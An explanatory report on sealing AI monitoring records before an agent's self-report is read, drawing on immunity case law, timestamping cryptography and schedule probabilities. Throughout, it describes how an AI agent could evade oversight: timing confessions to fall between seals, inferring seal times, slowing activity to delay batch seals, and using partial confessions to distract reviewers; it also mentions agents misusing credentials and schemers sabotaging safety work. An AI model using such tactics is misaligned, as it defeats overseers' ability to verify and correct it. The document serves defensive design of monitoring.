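# When to seal AI monitoring records: snapshot schedules and the timing of AI self-reports

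## Why monitoring records are sealed before an AI's self-report is read

Companies that run AI systems log what those systems do and use other programs, and sometimes people, to check for misbehaviour. An AI system can also report its own misbehaviour. To encourage such self-reports (also called confessions), a company may promise not to hold them against the system that makes them, while keeping the right to act on anything its monitors had already found. To keep that promise, the company has to distinguish what it had before the self-report from what it found because of it. One way is to seal its monitoring records by fixing a copy of them at a known moment, in a form that outsiders can check later. If the company does this before anyone reads the self-report, nothing in the copy can have come from reading it.

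Seals happen at particular times, but self-reports can arrive at any time. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) works for an operator, the company or team that runs the agent, its monitors and usually its logs. The operator seals its records every hour, most recently at 10:00.

- 10:05: the agent uses a database credential that it had no permission to use.
- 10:20: a monitor flags the act.
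- 10:25: the agent reports itself.
- 11:00: the operator takes its next seal.

The detection lag is the fifteen minutes between the act and the flag, and the gap is the hour between the two seals. The flag came five minutes before the self-report, so the self-report did not influence it. But an outsider looking at the 11:00 seal can confirm only that the flag existed by 11:00, and by then the operator had had the self-report for thirty-five minutes.

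### Why anyone would protect a self-report

An AI system that is penalized for reporting itself has a reason not to do it again. The law has long applied the same reasoning to people. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that immunity statutes exist because, for many offences, only the people involved can give useful testimony. The English Parliament used immunity against illegal gambling in 1710, when it spared winners further punishment if they answered the loser's charges and returned the money.

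With AI systems the mechanism can be more direct. Developers shape a model by rewarding some outputs over others, so if admissions lower the reward, training teaches the model to stop making them. To avoid this, the method described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) uses a separate score that rewards the confession for honesty alone and does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model capable of planning might also consider how people treated those who reported before it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) notes that people keep whatever they learn from negotiating with an AI, while the AI by default forgets the negotiation.

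If an AI's self-report were used against it, the operator could retrain the system, restrict its access, or withdraw it from service, and a regulator could sanction the operator. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer commenting on Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), lists cutting off computing power and revoking access keys among the possible penalties, and asks how anyone would stop a power-seeking model from evading them.

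Retraining a model after it self-reports is a difficult case because it can both penalize the model and repair it. In the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to support the company's ability to oversee and correct it, because a model may have flawed values without knowing it. An operator that promised never to retrain a self-reporting model would give up part of that ability. The *Model Amnesty Project* proposes something close to such a promise, in which people would agree not to switch off a qualifying AI or change its goals without its consent, in return for lawful and cooperative conduct. Redwood Research and others suggest compensation instead, which would let the operator fix a dangerous flaw revealed by a confession and make up the loss to the model. This seems more workable, though it leaves open what compensation a model would accept.

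Lawyers distinguish transactional immunity, a promise not to prosecute an offence at all, from a promise not to use the witness's statement. Sealing matters for the second kind of promise. Nobody needs to know what the monitors had found before 10:25 if the operator has granted a complete amnesty, since it will not act on the findings, or if it has made no promise at all.

### Use, derivative use and the two exceptions

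The operator uses a self-report directly if it cites the agent's own words as the reason for withdrawing the agent. Derivative use is less obvious because the operator cites only the database entry from 10:05, which it found by reading the self-report and learning where to look. In *Kastigar*, the Court held that the government may compel a witness to testify if it gives up both kinds of use, and that in a later prosecution it must prove that its evidence comes from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

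A later case shows how far derivative use reaches. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the Supreme Court dismissed an indictment that prosecutors had built on 13,120 pages of documents, because the defendant had produced them under a grant of immunity. The documents were real and nobody had forced him to write them, but the prosecutors could not show with reasonable particularity that they already knew the papers existed and that he had them.

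A raw log of the 10:05 database access exists from 10:05 onwards. Sealing it would prove that, but not that anyone had noticed the access. An agent's confession can point the operator to one line among millions, and that line is then in much the same position as Hubbell's papers. So the snapshot (the copy that the operator seals) has to include the monitors' flags, scores and notes as well as the underlying activity logs.

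Evidence can still be used despite the promise if it has an independent source, meaning it was not derived from the protected statement. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use evidence that police first saw during an illegal entry if a later search under a warrant was genuinely independent of that entry. The 10:20 flag would easily pass this test if it was recorded at 10:20. So would a log that the database's owner keeps for its own purposes and reviews on its own initiative.

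Inevitable discovery is a more generous rule that covers evidence investigators found some other way but would have found lawfully. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a suspect's unlawfully obtained statements had led police to a murdered child's body. The Supreme Court admitted evidence about the body because a search already under way would have reached it. In a variant of the earlier timeline, the monitor runs in batches and is due to review the morning's logs at 10:40. When the agent reports itself at 10:25, the monitor has not yet flagged the conduct but would have done so in that review.

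The judges in *Nix* disagreed about how much proof this sort of claim needs. Justice Brennan, dissenting, wanted clear and convincing evidence, because a court has to make a finding about something that never happened. The majority required only that discovery be more likely than not, because the question depended on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment". Those facts concerned the search, whose organiser had divided his maps into grids and whose teams had stopped two and a half miles from the body.

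Such facts could be easier to check for a software monitor than for a search party. If the operator had already sealed the monitor's code, settings and schedule, an outsider could run the same monitor over the same logs and see whether it raises the flag. This works less well if the monitor is a language model, since its outputs can vary from run to run. It also requires sealing things that most people wouldn't call "records", such as the monitor's code.

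American courts do not require anything like a seal. Justice Marshall came close to asking for one in *Murray*. By the majority's account of his dissent, he would have excluded the evidence unless police could point to a historically verifiable fact, such as a warrant application made before the illegal entry, showing that the entry had not affected the later search. The majority thought this unnecessary because a judge can disbelieve an officer whose assurances are implausible. Marshall's position looks stronger for AI monitoring, because the operator usually owns the logs, the monitors and the clock, and there may be nobody who can cross-examine the operator.

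These rules are borrowed from criminal law. *Kastigar* concerns the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, and *Murray* and *Nix* concern police misconduct. An AI system has no such right, and an operator that invites self-reports has done nothing wrong. The operator could therefore adopt the independent-source test but reject inevitable discovery, or set its own standard of proof.

### What a seal proves

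To seal a snapshot, an operator typically computes a short code from all its records and gives the code to someone the operator does not control. The usual tools are hash chains and trusted timestamps. If anyone later alters a record, the code no longer matches. An outsider with the code and the snapshot can therefore confirm that the records existed by the time of the seal and have not changed since.

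The seal shows an outsider only that a record existed by the time it was sealed, not when it was created. In the timeline, the flag is labelled "10:20", but the operator's own system wrote that label, and a flag typed in by hand at 10:50 could carry the same one. The 11:00 seal would look identical in both cases. A seal at 10:22 would have ruled out the later entry.

A seal does not make a record true. A monitor may flag an innocent act, and the seal will preserve that error. The sealed records may also be incomplete, because an operator can leave an embarrassing flag out of the snapshot and the code computed from the remaining records will still match. An operator could also file a vague accusation against every agent every hour, then produce the relevant one whenever an agent confesses. Each accusation would have existed before the self-report, but none would show that the operator knew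 anything. Someone therefore has to check what the sealed flag contains and how many others the operator sealed with it.

### Who could exploit the gap

The reporter, meaning the AI system that makes the self-report, could exploit the gap by waiting to confess. An agent that cares only about consequences to itself has little reason to confess at 10:06, when its act may never be noticed. If it learns at 10:20 that a monitor has flagged it, confessing before the 11:00 seal becomes attractive, because the confession will precede any proof that the operator knew. It might manage this without seeing the flag, if it knew roughly how long detection takes and when the next seal was due. If the operator then cannot prove that the flag came first, the flag is excluded along with the confession, and the agent gains protection for an act that the monitor had already caught.

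If the self-report arrives at 10:25 and the records are sealed at 11:00, the operator can read the report, write a matching flag, date it 10:20 and seal everything together. Outsiders would not be able to detect the taint (the influence of the protected statement on the evidence). An operator may instead want less evidence if a regulator might sanction it for poor supervision and the protection also extends to it. It may then prefer to discard a genuine 10:20 flag before the seal, or to prompt its agent for a quick self-report so that the protection covers as much as possible. Neither the operator nor the agent would have any reason to expose the other, because both would want the same outcome.

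Whether the gap favours the operator or the reporter depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. *Kastigar* puts it on the party that wants to use the evidence, so a record of uncertain date is useless to the operator and the gap helps the reporter. If the burden were reversed, and the operator's dates were accepted unless the reporter could refute them, the gap would help the operator. An AI system could rarely refute them, since it may have no copy of the logs and no memory of the events.

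### Promises and deals with AI systems

Sealing is one of several proposals for making promises that AI systems would have reason to believe. Redwood Research imagines offering a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its developers) a donation to a foundation set up to further its interests if it reveals its misalignment, discloses security holes and stops sabotaging safety work. Redwood considers credible commitment by humans the central bottleneck. Because courts will not enforce a contract with an AI, Nardo would have the company sign contracts with trusted people, who would promise to spend any payment as the AI asks. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* would have a developer reserve special markers for statements it vouches for, log every use of them, and publish a quarterly compliance report. The developer would also save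 the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of deployed systems so that it could still compensate them later.

Stephen Fowler, replying to Nardo, argued that these proposals enlarge the "attack surface" through which an AI could manipulate people, and that needing to bribe an AI into being safe means something has already gone badly wrong. Mikhail Samin made the more practical objection that an AI can hardly verify that a company made the contract and is not faking the AI's surroundings. Forethought concedes much of this. Testers routinely lie to AI systems, developers select what those systems see, and no law forbids defrauding them.

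A seal lets an outsider who holds the code catch an operator that breaks its promise afterwards and passes off derived evidence as old evidence, even if the agent never finds out. It does not answer Samin's broader objection, because the agent deciding whether to confess at 10:25 sees only what its operator shows it. In the same discussion, Hernandez recommended similar measures, tamper-evident histories of an AI's actions and mandatory outside audits, though her aim was to let a court detect breaches by the AI.

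None of these writers cites a developer that already seals monitor outputs before anyone hears a self-report, or a statute that requires it. The nearest developer practice is a disclosure process that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. According to Outlook India's *You Are Freed* (2026), any employee can flag misbehaviour by a model, which starts an investigation with a deadline for each step, a check for affected third parties, and possibly publication. The article does not list sealing as a step. OpenAI did say, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* (2026), that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves", and sealing is meant to provide such evidence. Sealing before self-reports is best understood as a proposal that draws on legal and engineering practice.

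## How much room each sealing schedule leaves: periodic, random and continuous

Outsiders can verify that a monitor's flag came before the self-report only if the records were sealed between the two. An operator can't guarantee a seal in that interval every time, but it can choose how often to seal, how regularly, and who knows the times. Those choices determine how likely a genuine flag is to go unproved, and how much anyone can change that likelihood through timing.

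### A model with four times

The agent acts at time A, a monitor first flags the act at F, and the self-report reaches the operator at R. The last seal before R is at S. In the earlier example of the misused database credential, A is 10:05, F is 10:20, R is 10:25 and S is 10:00.

R must be the time when the operator could first have read the report. If R were the time when someone opened or logged it, the operator could set R to whatever time it liked.

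Records count as proved independent of the self-report only if the operator sealed them before R. The flag is therefore unproved if it came after S, the last seal before R. Let h be the monitor's head start, the time from F to R (five minutes in the example). Under any schedule, the chance that the flag is unproved is the chance that more than h passes between S and R.

This rule is strict, and it will throw out good evidence, including the genuine 10:20 flag.

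More careful scheduling helps little in two situations. If the agent reports before any monitor has flagged the act, there is no flag to seal. If the last seal falls between the act and the flag, that seal covers only the raw log.

### Three ways for a report to land in the gap

An agent's report can arrive before the next seal by chance, leaving the flag unproved. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about the schedule reports five minutes after the flag. With hourly seals, a five-minute window contains a seal one time in twelve, so the flag goes unproved eleven times in twelve. If the agent took fifty minutes to report, the flag would go unproved only one time in six. Operators want prompt reports, but these usually arrive before the next seal.

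A model could also choose when to act. Every record of an incident falls between two seals if the model acts at 10:01, a monitor flags the act at 10:16, and the model reports it at 10:59. The monitor flagged the act 43 minutes before the model reported it, but the operator can't prove any of that lead. A model that controls only when it reports has less freedom, since a flag at 10:50 leaves it only ten minutes before the next seal.

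The operator can change the timing of the report or the seal, and may have a motive to put either one first. If it wants to use the evidence, it wants a seal before the report. Suppose the report arrives at 10:58. The operator reads it at once, writes a matching flag at 10:59, lets the 11:00 seal run, and logs the report as received at 11:02. The forged flag then appears to satisfy the rule. Taking an unscheduled seal before logging the report would have the same effect.

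An operator that fears a regulator may instead want its agent's report to arrive before the seal. It can prompt the agent for a quick report, or hold the seal back until a report has come in and blame a network fault. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system whose operator periodically anchors its log by publishing a short code computed from it on a public blockchain. The paper lists the operator's ability to delay anchoring strategically among the system's limitations, and says it would help if an outside party monitored how regularly the anchors arrive.

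A prompt honest report and a timed one can leave identical records. A flag at 10:20, a report at 10:25 and a seal at 11:00 could come from an agent that reported as soon as it recognized its mistake or from one that planned the whole sequence. A report that comes before the first seal after the flag is weak evidence of planning. Suppose 10% of reporters time their reports, seals are hourly, and each report comes twenty minutes after the flag. All timed reports then come before that seal, as do two-thirds of untimed ones (the next part derives this). Such a report therefore raises the probability of timing from 10% to only about 14% (0.1 divided by 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3). An operator that withdrew protection from all such reports would penalize six honest reporters for every one that had timed its report.

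### Twenty minutes' head start, one seal an hour

Keep the head start at twenty minutes and let the seals average one an hour.

With seals exactly on the hour, a twenty-minute window contains a seal only if it opens in the last twenty minutes of an hour. If the reporter ignores the schedule, the flag is equally likely to come at any minute, so the chance of no seal in the window is 2/3. A reporter that knows the schedule and can steer the window can raise that chance to 1, for example with a flag at 10:10 and a report at 10:30. This is the worst case, because steering the whole window also takes a fair idea of the detection lag. For any spacing T longer than the window length h, the chance of no seal is 1 − h/T if the reporter doesn't time the window and 1 if it does.

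The operator could instead seal at random with a constant hazard rate, so that the chance of a seal in the next minute is always the same, about 1/60 here, however long ago the last seal was. If we divide twenty minutes into n equal slices, each slice passes without a seal with probability about 1 − 1/(3n). The chance that all of them do is about (1 − 1/(3n))^n, which tends to e^(−1/3), or about 0.72, as n grows. In general, the chance of going a time h without a seal is e^(−h/T), where T is now the average spacing.

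That figure is the same for a reporter that tries to time its report. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) illustrates why with a bus stop. If buses arrive at a constant hazard rate, a passenger waits, on average, the full mean interval between buses, however long ago the last one left. Likewise, the time since the last seal doesn't help a model predict the next one, so the model cannot plan to report just before a seal.

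The drawback of random sealing is a slightly worse result for honest reporters, 0.72 compared with 0.67. Random seals sometimes fall close together, and a second seal a minute after the first adds little evidence.

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) finds the same trade-off in a computer security game. Two players compete for a shared resource such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any moment, but each move lowers that player's score, and neither learns who holds the resource except by moving. The paper compares schedules in which the gaps between moves are independent draws from one distribution. When the opponent gets no feedback during play, and so cannot exploit regular timing, evenly spaced moves with a random starting point do better than any other such schedule at the same average rate.

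A third design puts one seal at a secret random minute in each clock hour. A twenty-minute window inside a single hour has a 2/3 chance of containing no seal. If the window straddles two hours, covering a fraction a of the first and b of the second, the chance that it contains neither of their independent seals is (1 − a)(1 − b). Since a + b = 1/3, this equals 2/3 + ab, which is largest when the hour boundary cuts the window in half. The chance is then (5/6)², or 25/36, about 0.69.

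So a reporter that knows this design but not the draws can reach at most 0.69, while an untimed report averages about 0.67. The design also limits the gap to two hours. Under a constant hazard rate, gaps have no limit, and about one in seven lasts longer than two hours. On these numbers, the hidden hourly draw looks like the best of the three.

### What changes when past seals are visible

The hidden hourly draw keeps its advantage only while past seals stay hidden too. If a reporter can see that this hour's seal came at 10:25, it knows that no other seal will come before 11:00, which leaves thirty-five minutes free. In two hours out of three, the seal comes in the first forty minutes and leaves at least twenty minutes free. A reporter that waits for such an hour is certain to get twenty minutes without a seal.

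Waiting hardly matters. A window that opens right after the next seal has a 2/3 chance of ending within the same hour, in which case it is certain to stay clear. Otherwise it runs an average of ten minutes into the following hour and avoids that hour's seal with probability 5/6. Its overall chance of avoiding a seal is therefore 17/18, or about 0.94.

Van Dijk and colleagues prove a similar result for their game. If the opponent learns when the defender last moved, evenly spaced moves are a poor choice, because the opponent can move right after the defender each time and hold the resource almost continuously. The defender can prevent this only by moving so often that the opponent would lose more than it gains from each seizure. If the defender's moves follow a constant hazard rate, knowing the last one gives the opponent no advantage, and the opponent's best reply is to move at regular intervals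 or to give up. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a related effect in inspection theory. For a single inspection in a fixed period, it puts the expected time to detection at about 37% of the period if the inspected party must choose in advance when to act, and at half the period if that party can react to the inspection.

One result in *FlipIt* should not carry over to sealing. In simulations, the defender did even better by waiting a fixed time after each move before starting the random clock, because both players then moved less often and lost fewer points for moving. But a reporter needs just one unsealed window, and a fixed wait after each visible seal provides it. With a wait of twenty minutes and a random delay averaging forty, seals still average one an hour, and the twenty minutes after each one are always free of seals. Even a wait of ten minutes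 followed by a random delay averaging fifty raises the chance that those twenty minutes are free from 0.72 to e^(−1/5), about 0.82.

A constant hazard rate prevents a model from forecasting the next seal, but not from checking whether one has already happened. Suppose a monitor flags an act at 10:20, and at 10:40 the model can see whether a seal has come in between. If none has, reporting brings protection. If one has, the flag is already safe, and a model that cares only about consequences to itself has less reason to report. The chance that no seal falls in those 20 minutes is still 0.72, but every report that such a model chooses to make will come before the flag is sealed. The operator could reduce this effect by keeping past seal times from the monitored system for a while. That is hard if the operator anchors seals on a public ledger, where each entry is visible almost at once. An outside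 witness could instead receive each code immediately and publish it the next day, though everyone else would then have to wait to check it.

The operator takes the snapshots, so it knows when past seals were made. Future seal times can be kept secret from it only if someone else draws them. This matters more for random schedules than for regular ones. Any watcher can see that a seal due at 11:00 is late if it arrives at 11:07, but on a random schedule a two-hour gap between seals may be chance or a deliberate delay. A sensible arrangement would have an outsider draw the times, request each code when it is due, and record how long the operator took to answer. Extra seals that the operator takes on its own initiative would not count.

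Keeping an hourly sealing schedule secret does little to restrain an operator that acts quickly. If the operator sees a flag and gets its agent to report within one minute, random seals averaging one an hour leave the flag unproved with probability e^(−1/60), about 0.98.

### Seals every five minutes

Shortening the spacing does much more than randomizing it. Keep the head start at twenty minutes and seal every five.

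If seals are evenly spaced five minutes apart, any twenty-minute window contains four of them, so the chance of none is 0 whether or not anyone is timing the report. If seals occur at random with a constant hazard rate, the window contains four on average, and the chance of none is e^(−4), about 0.02. If one seal is placed at random in each five-minute slot, any twenty-minute window covers at least three whole slots and so contains at least three seals. The chance of none is then 0, whether or not past seals are visible.

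The table gives the chance that no seal falls between a flag and a report twenty minutes later.

| Schedule | Hourly, untimed report | Hourly, timed report | Five-minute, untimed report | Five-minute, timed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, known times | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, constant hazard rate | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One random seal per slot, past seals hidden | 0.67 | at most 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
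| One random seal per slot, past seals visible | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the operator could rely on a head start of twenty minutes, it would have no reason to randomize, because three evenly spaced seals an hour would catch every case. Random seals would have to come about nine times an hour to catch 95% of cases, and no rate would guarantee catching all of them.

But the head start can vary. A model that reports four minutes after the flag can fit between five-minute seals. With regular seals, the chance that no seal falls in those four minutes is 1 if the model can time the window and 1/5 if it does not. The chance is e^(−4/5), about 0.45, under a constant hazard rate, and at most 0.36 with one hidden seal per five-minute slot. Frequent sealing shortens the window, so anyone who wants to use it must act quickly, but the choice between regular and random seals still matters at this smaller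 scale.

It also makes a report that lands in the gap more suspicious. If one reporter in ten is timing its reports, as assumed earlier, a four-minute window that falls between two five-minute seals raises that probability from 10% to about 36%. With twenty-minute windows and hourly seals, it rose only to 14%. Most of the reports in the gap would still be honest, and reports that agents make within seconds will nearly always land there. The operator can handle those cases differently, by taking a seal when a report is announced and before anyone reads it.

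### How much material is unsealed on average

The chances given so far are for a single flag. An operator might also ask how many minutes of records it could not prove if a report arrived now. The answer is the time since the last seal.

With evenly spaced seals, the unsealed stretch before a report averages half the spacing, or thirty minutes for hourly seals. With random seals at a constant hazard rate, it averages the full mean spacing, or sixty minutes, even though the operator seals just as often. This is because long gaps take up more of the day than short ones, so a report is more likely to arrive during a long gap. For example, if gaps of 10 and 110 minutes alternate, the average gap is an hour, but a report arriving at a random moment has an 11 in 12 chance of falling in the long one, and the average unsealed stretch is about fifty-one minutes.

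*Optimal time estimation and the clock uncertainty relation for stochastic processes* (2024) derives the average wait until the next event as E[τ²]/(2E[τ]), where τ is the length of a gap between events and E denotes an average. The average time since the previous event is the same. For seals exactly an hour apart, the formula gives 3,600/120 = 30 minutes. If seals occur at random with a constant hazard rate, averaging one an hour, the average squared gap doubles to 7,200 and the result is 60 minutes. With one seal at a random time in each clock hour, the gaps have a mean of 60 and a variance of 600, so the average squared gap is 4,200 and the result is 35 minutes. At five-minute spacing, the three results are 2.5, 5 and about 2.9 minutes.

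An operator that worries mainly about losing evidence when honest reports come promptly should therefore prefer regular seals. Sealing at a constant hazard rate doubles the average unsealed stretch, which isn't worthwhile if nobody is timing their actions around the seals.

### What "continuous" sealing means

A continuous log may still have gaps, because "continuous" usually describes how the operator adds records to its own log, not how soon an outsider can check them.

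Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that works in two stages. First, each new record includes a code computed from the previous record, so the records form a chain, and changing or swapping earlier entries breaks the links that follow. The latest code, called the log head, depends on every record so far. Second, the system groups the records into batches, computes one code per batch, combines it with the previous batch's code, and places the result on a public blockchain. Outsiders can check only what has reached the blockchain. The researchers write that placing results there more often shortens the period when records are exposed but does not eliminate it.

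In the credential example, a continuous log would record the flag first and the self-report in a later entry. The company's own staff could rely on that order if they trusted whoever runs the log, but an outsider has less evidence of it. If the last anchor was at 10:00 and the next is due at 11:00, the operator can go back to the 10:00 chain, add an invented flag labelled 10:20, recompute every later link, and anchor the new version at 11:00. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested forked logs of this kind and could not detect them without anchors, because each branch is internally consistent. So in the timing model S is the time of the last anchor, and the calculations above apply unchanged.

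*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that an append-only log that the operator runs within its own systems can give evidence of tampering but does not remove the need to trust the operator.

Batching can also accidentally give the agent control of the schedule. If a batch closes after a fixed number of records, the time between seals depends on how busy the agent is. A batch of 100 closes in under two minutes at one record a second but takes an hour and forty minutes at one record a minute, so an agent that slows down postpones the next seal. A time limit on each batch would prevent this.

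Cryptographers worked through much of this when they designed timestamping services for documents. In a scheme that Haber and Stornetta published in 1991, a service links each document's stamp to the one before, and they argued that nobody needed to trust the service. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, by Just, showed that a user working with the service could backdate a new document by attaching it behind an old entry, creating a fork. Someone who checked forward from the false stamp would find nothing wrong. The user could even prepare by stamping meaningless documents at intervals, to create places where a backdated one would fit later. The attack needs a dishonest user and a dishonest service to cooperate, so an operator that both writes the flags and keeps the log could carry it out alone.

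Buldas, Laud and colleagues explain in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* that if a later entry in a chain depends on an earlier one, the earlier document existed when the later entry was made. This does not prove that the later document was absent when the earlier one was written. If the flag is at entry 500 and the self-report is at entry 501, the chain shows that the flag existed by the time the operator logged the report, but the operator may already have had the report when it wrote entry 500. R therefore has to be the moment of first access to the report, which the log alone cannot establish.

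Their design also has the service immediately give each submitter a signed receipt tied to everything in the chain up to that point. Once an outsider holds the receipt, the service cannot rearrange earlier entries without detection. An operator could approach truly continuous sealing by sending every new log head to an outside party as soon as it exists, which would reduce the gap to the transmission delay, if the overhead were acceptable. But an operator could still show different histories to different outsiders. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording AI agents' runs, counters this by having a group of independent witnesses sign each checkpoint of the log before anyone accepts it.

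Proving that a report came after a seal requires a different technique. Buldas and colleagues have the signer timestamp a fresh random number, then include that stamp in the document, sign the document, and timestamp the signature. The signing must have happened between the two stamps. A self-report could likewise quote the log head from the latest anchor, and a report that quotes the 11:00 log head cannot have been written before 11:00. An operator might evade this check by reading a first version at 10:58 and asking the agent to rewrite it after the seal, so the first copy would have to go to someone outside the company.

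## Sealing triggered by the self-report itself

Seals made on a schedule, whether fixed or random, may not come when the operator needs them. An operator can also seal in response to an event, such as a monitor's flag, a risky action by the agent, or the agent's announcement that it has something to report.

### Which event should trigger the seal

Sealing on each flag would work well in the credential example, because the seal would come at 10:20, five minutes before the self-report, and would cover exactly the record that the operator later wants to prove. But the operator's own software triggers the seal, so an operator that doesn't want the evidence can withhold the flag without causing a late seal that would reveal the omission. An agent that can see when seals happen could also infer from an unscheduled one that a monitor has found something.

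Sealing triggered by a risky action happens earlier. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a position paper that reports no tests, proposes anchoring routine messages in periodic batches, but anchoring privilege changes, data transfers, calls to outside tools and signs of an incident immediately. In the example, that seal would come at 10:05, too early to include the flag, but it would still preserve the raw log in case someone later needs to run a monitor over it. This works only if the operator's list of risky actions includes the action in the example.

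Sealing the records when the AI announces a self-report captures every flag that already exists. If the operator seals them before reading the report, none of those flags could have been written to match it. Flags and risky actions are useful extra triggers, but neither marks the point after which new evidence is no longer provably independent of the report.

### Announce, seal, then open

American antitrust practice splits a self-report into two stages. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a company seeking leniency a "marker", which holds its place at the front of the line for a limited period while its lawyers gather the details. This matters because the second company to apply has sometimes lost by only a few hours, according to the Department. But the applicant has to describe some of the conduct to get a marker, whereas sealing requires a first stage in which the operator learns nothing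 about what happened.

The Department of Justice's *Steps to Avoid Taint*, archived guidance on immunized witnesses, advises prosecutors to prepare a signed and dated memorandum before the witness testifies, listing the evidence they already have, with its dates and sources. A statutory notice period before some immunized testimony gives them time to write it.

An intake seal combines these two practices and carries out both within seconds. The combination is a proposed design rather than a documented practice, and the times here are illustrative.

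1. At 10:25:00, the agent encrypts its report and sends it to an outside party, which tells the operator only that a report has arrived.
2. At 10:25:01, the outside party requests the current log head. The operator's system freezes a snapshot of all logs and monitor outputs and returns the log head computed from it.
3. At 10:25:03, the outside party signs a receipt containing the log head, a short code computed from the encrypted report, and the time. It gives the receipt to the agent and keeps a copy.
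4. At 10:25:04, the outside party releases the key and the operator opens the report.

The 10:20 flag is in the snapshot, so the operator can prove that it existed before anyone read the report. The same holds for any flag that exists when the report is announced, even one written a second earlier. In the timing model, S now always falls between F and R for these flags.

Sealing the records when a self-report arrives removes the reward for waiting. If an agent learns of the flag at 10:20 and rushes to confess, its confession triggers a seal, and the sealed records prove that the flag came first. The agent can still confess before the monitors flag anything, which is what the operator wants.

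The operator also loses its opportunity, because it cannot write a flag to match a report it has not read. But it learns at 10:25:00 that a report exists, and perhaps which agent sent it, so if it took several minutes to return the log head, it could first add a vague accusation to the log. The outside party should therefore time the response and treat a slow one as a failed seal.

The agent could submit only a hash (a short code computed from the text) and produce the text later. *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) describes services that publish such hashes, giving submitters the option to prove later what they submitted. That option is a weakness here because an agent could submit hashes of five different confessions and reveal only the convenient one, and an agent without lasting memory could lose the text. If the outside party holds both the encrypted report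 and the key, it can open everything that agents submit.

Receipts of roughly this kind already work. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that pays users when an agent breaks a stated promise. After every record, the provider's software signs the number of records so far and a hash of them all, and sends both to the user, who can then detect any later change. For self-reports, the receipt should probably leave out the count, because an agent that announced two reports could compare the counts and infer that a monitor had written something in between. If the log rarely gets new records, even a changed hash would reveal this, so the hash should cover the records of many agents.

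### Monitor outputs that do not exist yet

Suppose the agent reports its database access at 10:10, and the monitor reviews that access at 10:20, as before. The intake seal then covers the raw log but no flag, because the monitor hasn't reached the access yet.

Such cases will be common, because review takes time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. A self-report in the first few minutes could have come before the flag, and one made shortly afterwards could have come before any human note. Human review can also come much later. At Anthropic, it almost always happens within a week, according to the same paper.

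The remedy is to seal everything that determines what the monitors will do next: the raw logs, the monitor's exact version and settings, and the order of the queue. Bindschaedler and colleagues' logging system already records which guardrails checked each action, their verdicts and the policy version in force. The proposal to seal the queue as well rests on design reasoning. After sealing, review continues as though no self-report had arrived. If the sealed version of the monitor reviews the sealed log in its original place in the queue and flags the act at 10:20, the flag is independent of the self-report even though it came later.

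The queue order matters most for human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. If the operator moves the confessing agent's transcript to the top of the queue, the confession led to the reviewer's finding, even if the reviewer doesn't know the agent confessed. An outsider can detect the move only if the operator has sealed the original order and the rule for choosing what people read.

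The reviewers also must not know about the self-report. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested how much an AI auditor's findings depend on other agents' conclusions. Six agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, one step contained a defect, and each agent filed a report that could name a suspected step. In one set of runs, when no agent had named the right step, an auditor reading their reports found it 4.1% of the time. The figure rose to 45.2% when Arslan deleted the single clause naming a suspect, and was 60.3% when the auditor worked from the raw documents. But when an agent had named the right step, deleting the clause cut accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

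A confession differs from a mistaken fault report, so the percentages may not apply to confessions. But a reviewer that has read a confession could easily find what the confession mentions and miss what it omits. The reviewer's agreement would therefore add little evidence, and an agent could use a partial confession to distract the reviewer from something worse.

Blind review conflicts with responding to emergencies. If the report warns of a script that will delete a database at 11:00, someone has to stop the script. Whoever does so should stay out of the review, and the monitor should work from the sealed copy, because the intervention changes the live records. For human testimony, the Department of Justice's guidance recommends keeping a verbatim record in a secure place with documented access, and listing the dates and sources of all later evidence. An operator could adopt both measures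 unchanged for AI self-reports.

### Why running the monitor again may give another answer

An outsider who re-runs a sealed language-model monitor to check the 10:20 flag may get a different output even if nobody has changed anything.

The cause is that computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process many requests together, and the lengths of the other requests can change the order of the additions. When two possible next words are almost tied, the difference can change which one is chosen, and all the following text then builds on that word. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, changed only the accompanying requests and found that the generated texts agreed 52.59% of the time. Some hardware settings caused variation even with one request at a time. In one such case, a candidate word's score fell from 24.625 to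 24.5 at the 280th step, which changed the rest of the text.

Verdicts are more stable than wording. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four language-model judges ten times on the same answers at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge, but the rate was about 40% on items where the main judge's verdict ever changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two other models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to monitoring because its judge assessed how honestly agents had reported incomplete work. Eight repeated verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of 774 runs. Re-running a monitor should therefore settle clear cases but be much less reliable on the borderline cases that people are most likely to dispute.

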